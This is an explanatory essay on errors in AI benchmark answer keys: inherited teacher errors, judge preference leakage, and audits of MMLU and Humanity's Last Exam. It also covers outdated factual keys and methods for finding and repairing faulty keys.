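| Model being tested | Answers that are true | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything truthfully | 100 | 90 |
| Gives the teacher's answer every time | 90 | 100 |
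| Gets 81 of the other 90 right and repeats the teacher's 10 errors | 81 | 91 |

The model in the last row gives 19 false answers and still beats one that gives none.

A student of the same teacher gains the most from such a key, because a model gets credit on the 10 faulty questions only by giving the teacher's false answer. An unrelated model that doesn't know when the Opera House opened might guess 1971 or 1978 and get no credit. The student gets credit because it learned 1975, the date in the key, from its training data. An outdated key similarly favors a student whose knowledge is as old as the teacher's.

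*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), which introduces a test with model-written answers, argues that systematic errors in an answer key affect all models equally and so don't distort rankings. That holds only if no model is more likely than the others to share the errors. The claim can be roughly true. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, removing 125 questions with suspect keys raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points and changed the ranking only by separating two models that had been tied. But that study didn't set out to test models trained on answers from the same model that wrote the key.

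At least one model does seem to share an answer key's errors. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested 114 models, including six reward models, on seven benchmarks. Reward models score answers and often guide the training of other models. One of the six, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with apparently wrong labels 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for its peers. Its 40 million training pairs came from public datasets, which may have contained the test items or text derived from them. The model may also have been over-tuned to one of the tests, and the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

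Models may not always have this advantage. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) found that models did no better on questions they had generated themselves. Those questions came from documents, which probably kept many of the models' false beliefs out of the answer key.

A related bias affects tests in which a model judges the answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained one copy of Mistral 7B on GPT-4o's answers and another on Gemini 1.5's, then had both teachers compare the two students. On average, the win rate each teacher gave its own student was 23.6 percent above the mean of the rates the two teachers gave that student. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the teachers, the bias was close to zero. The bias was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. Where it had been strong, rewriting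 the answers to remove their style reduced it considerably. The judges were therefore probably responding more to familiar style than to shared factual errors. Scoring against a fixed answer key avoids the bias toward style, but still gives full credit to an answer that repeats an error in the key.

### Errors made by people, programs and models

People made most of the errors in the best-known case. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects that students assembled from textbooks, exams and websites. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject. They sorted the faults into five types:

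- an unclear question
- unclear answer options
- no correct option
- more than one correct option
- a wrong key

Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49 percent of all MMLU questions had at least one fault. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and at least 30 had a wrong answer key. Many faults were copying errors, such as recording C when the source gave B. Dropping the faulty virology questions moved a Llama model from sixteenth place to joint first, although only three points had separated it from the leaders. In law and logic, some models matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. The researchers see this as possible evidence that the models had memorized the test.

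Removing the questions that models answer correctly can greatly increase a test's share of wrong answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. According to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organizers removed any question that an AI model answered correctly during testing. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, that models correctly answer 80 percent of the other 950, and that they never give the answer listed in a wrong key. The filter would leave 190 questions with correct keys and all 50 with wrong ones, raising the share of wrong keys from 5 to 21 percent.

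Human review might have caught these errors, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question. The 29 percent is an outside estimate, and the exam's makers later found 18 percent in their own check. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reported in April that the organizers had removed all the errors correctly identified through a public bug bounty.

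Later audits found many more errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed the wording or the worked solution but not the answer key. After revision, the tested models scored roughly 7 to 10 points higher on the whole exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or the answer had changed.

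Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine apparent model errors on six physics tests. The physicists attributed 194 of the 308 errors to the test materials, 95 to the grading and 19 to the model. Those 194 include ambiguous questions as well as wrong answer keys. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent after the researchers dropped 86 of the 202 questions, all of which the model had failed in earlier runs. If it failed them again, dropping them would by itself raise its score to about 82 percent, so the gain depends on the experts' verdicts about those questions.

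Answer keys generated by a program can also be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a tax test in which the program that computed the answers let an amount fall below zero, contrary to the instructions. Correcting this changed 27 of 300 reference answers. According to the paper, such errors can also end up in intermediate answers that a benchmark supplies to later tasks. Land and Bikel found mistakes from older tests in newer ones built from them, sometimes repeated across many variants of the same question.

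Answer keys written by models also contain errors. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), a manual check of 80 generated questions found three with wrong keys and three with no correct option, or 7.5 percent in all. That sample is too small to show whether the rate is higher than MMLU's. The greater danger is that the same teacher may write both the key and the student's training data, so the student may have learned the key's errors. Students could not have learned an MMLU contributor's copying mistakes before the test existed.

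### Keys that were right when someone wrote them

Jiang and colleagues also measured how many answers in the keys of five popular tests of factual knowledge had become outdated. They used a model to pick out questions whose answers can change, then searched the web in July 2025 for the current answers. The last column below is the product of the other two percentages.

| Test | Questions whose answer can change | Of those, outdated keys | Outdated keys in the whole test |
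|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

SelfAware's answer key, for example, lists China as the most populous country, which is now India. Depending on the test, GPT-4o mini lost credit for giving the current answer on 17 to 24 percent of the questions whose answers can change.

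These figures are probably too high. A manual check found that about one in ten of the answers found by search was wrong, and each wrong answer could make a correct answer key look outdated. The BoolQ figure is especially hard to believe, since random yes-or-no answers would disagree with the key only about half the time.

### Ways to repair a key

Dating every reference answer shows when it needs another check. The date doesn't supply the new answer, and an automatic search may not find it either. Jiang and colleagues' search system found answers on Wikipedia for only 22 percent of the questions and had to use the wider web for the rest. Its instructions also allowed it to stop with information that was not the most recent. Putting the date in the question, as in "Was the Concert Hall open in March 2021?", keeps the answer key valid indefinitely, but the test no longer measures whether a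 model knows the current answer.

Using a different model to write the key, especially one from another family, weakens the link between the key and the student. Li and colleagues found that the judges' bias fell from 23.6 to 8.9 percent when the judge was a model closely related to the teacher, and to 2.8 percent when it was more distantly related. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same web text and can pick up the same misconceptions from it.

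Many models together can show which keys deserve a check. Land and Bikel estimate the probability that a model of ability $\theta$ matches the key as

$$P = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The probability starts near $c$ for weak models and approaches $d$ for strong ones. For each question, they compare how well $d=1$ and $d=0$ fit the results. If $d=0$ fits better, stronger models match the key less often, so the key is probably wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95 percent had wrong keys, according to labels from GPT-5.4. The method can't detect a false answer that the strong models share, and neither can a check that relies on another strong model's labels.

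People can settle some of these cases by consulting sources, but experts are scarce and sometimes disagree. Ansari and colleagues could review only 56 of the 70 challenges in one physics test, and Zhai and colleagues left more than a quarter of Humanity's Last Exam unresolved. For a question about corruption in Ethiopia in 2013, Gema and colleagues found one reputable source that supported MMLU's answer key and another that conflicted with it.

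To save effort, reviewers often start with the questions that models get wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found two wrong keys in a high school statistics exam by reviewing questions that at most one model had answered correctly. The audit in *Jais 3* (2026) looked at Arabic test questions that at least one strong model had missed, and removed 5.3 percent of 69,168 items, about half of them for wrong keys. Reviewing only missed questions overlooks the errors that a student has learned from its teacher, because the student's answers to those questions match the key. In the 100-question example, a company that tested only a student that copies the teacher would see a perfect score and have nothing to review. The audit in *From Small to Large* also included 60 random questions on which all twelve models had matched the key, without telling the auditor which ones they were. The auditor was a model,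 so a company that did the same would still need people to check some of those questions against current documents.
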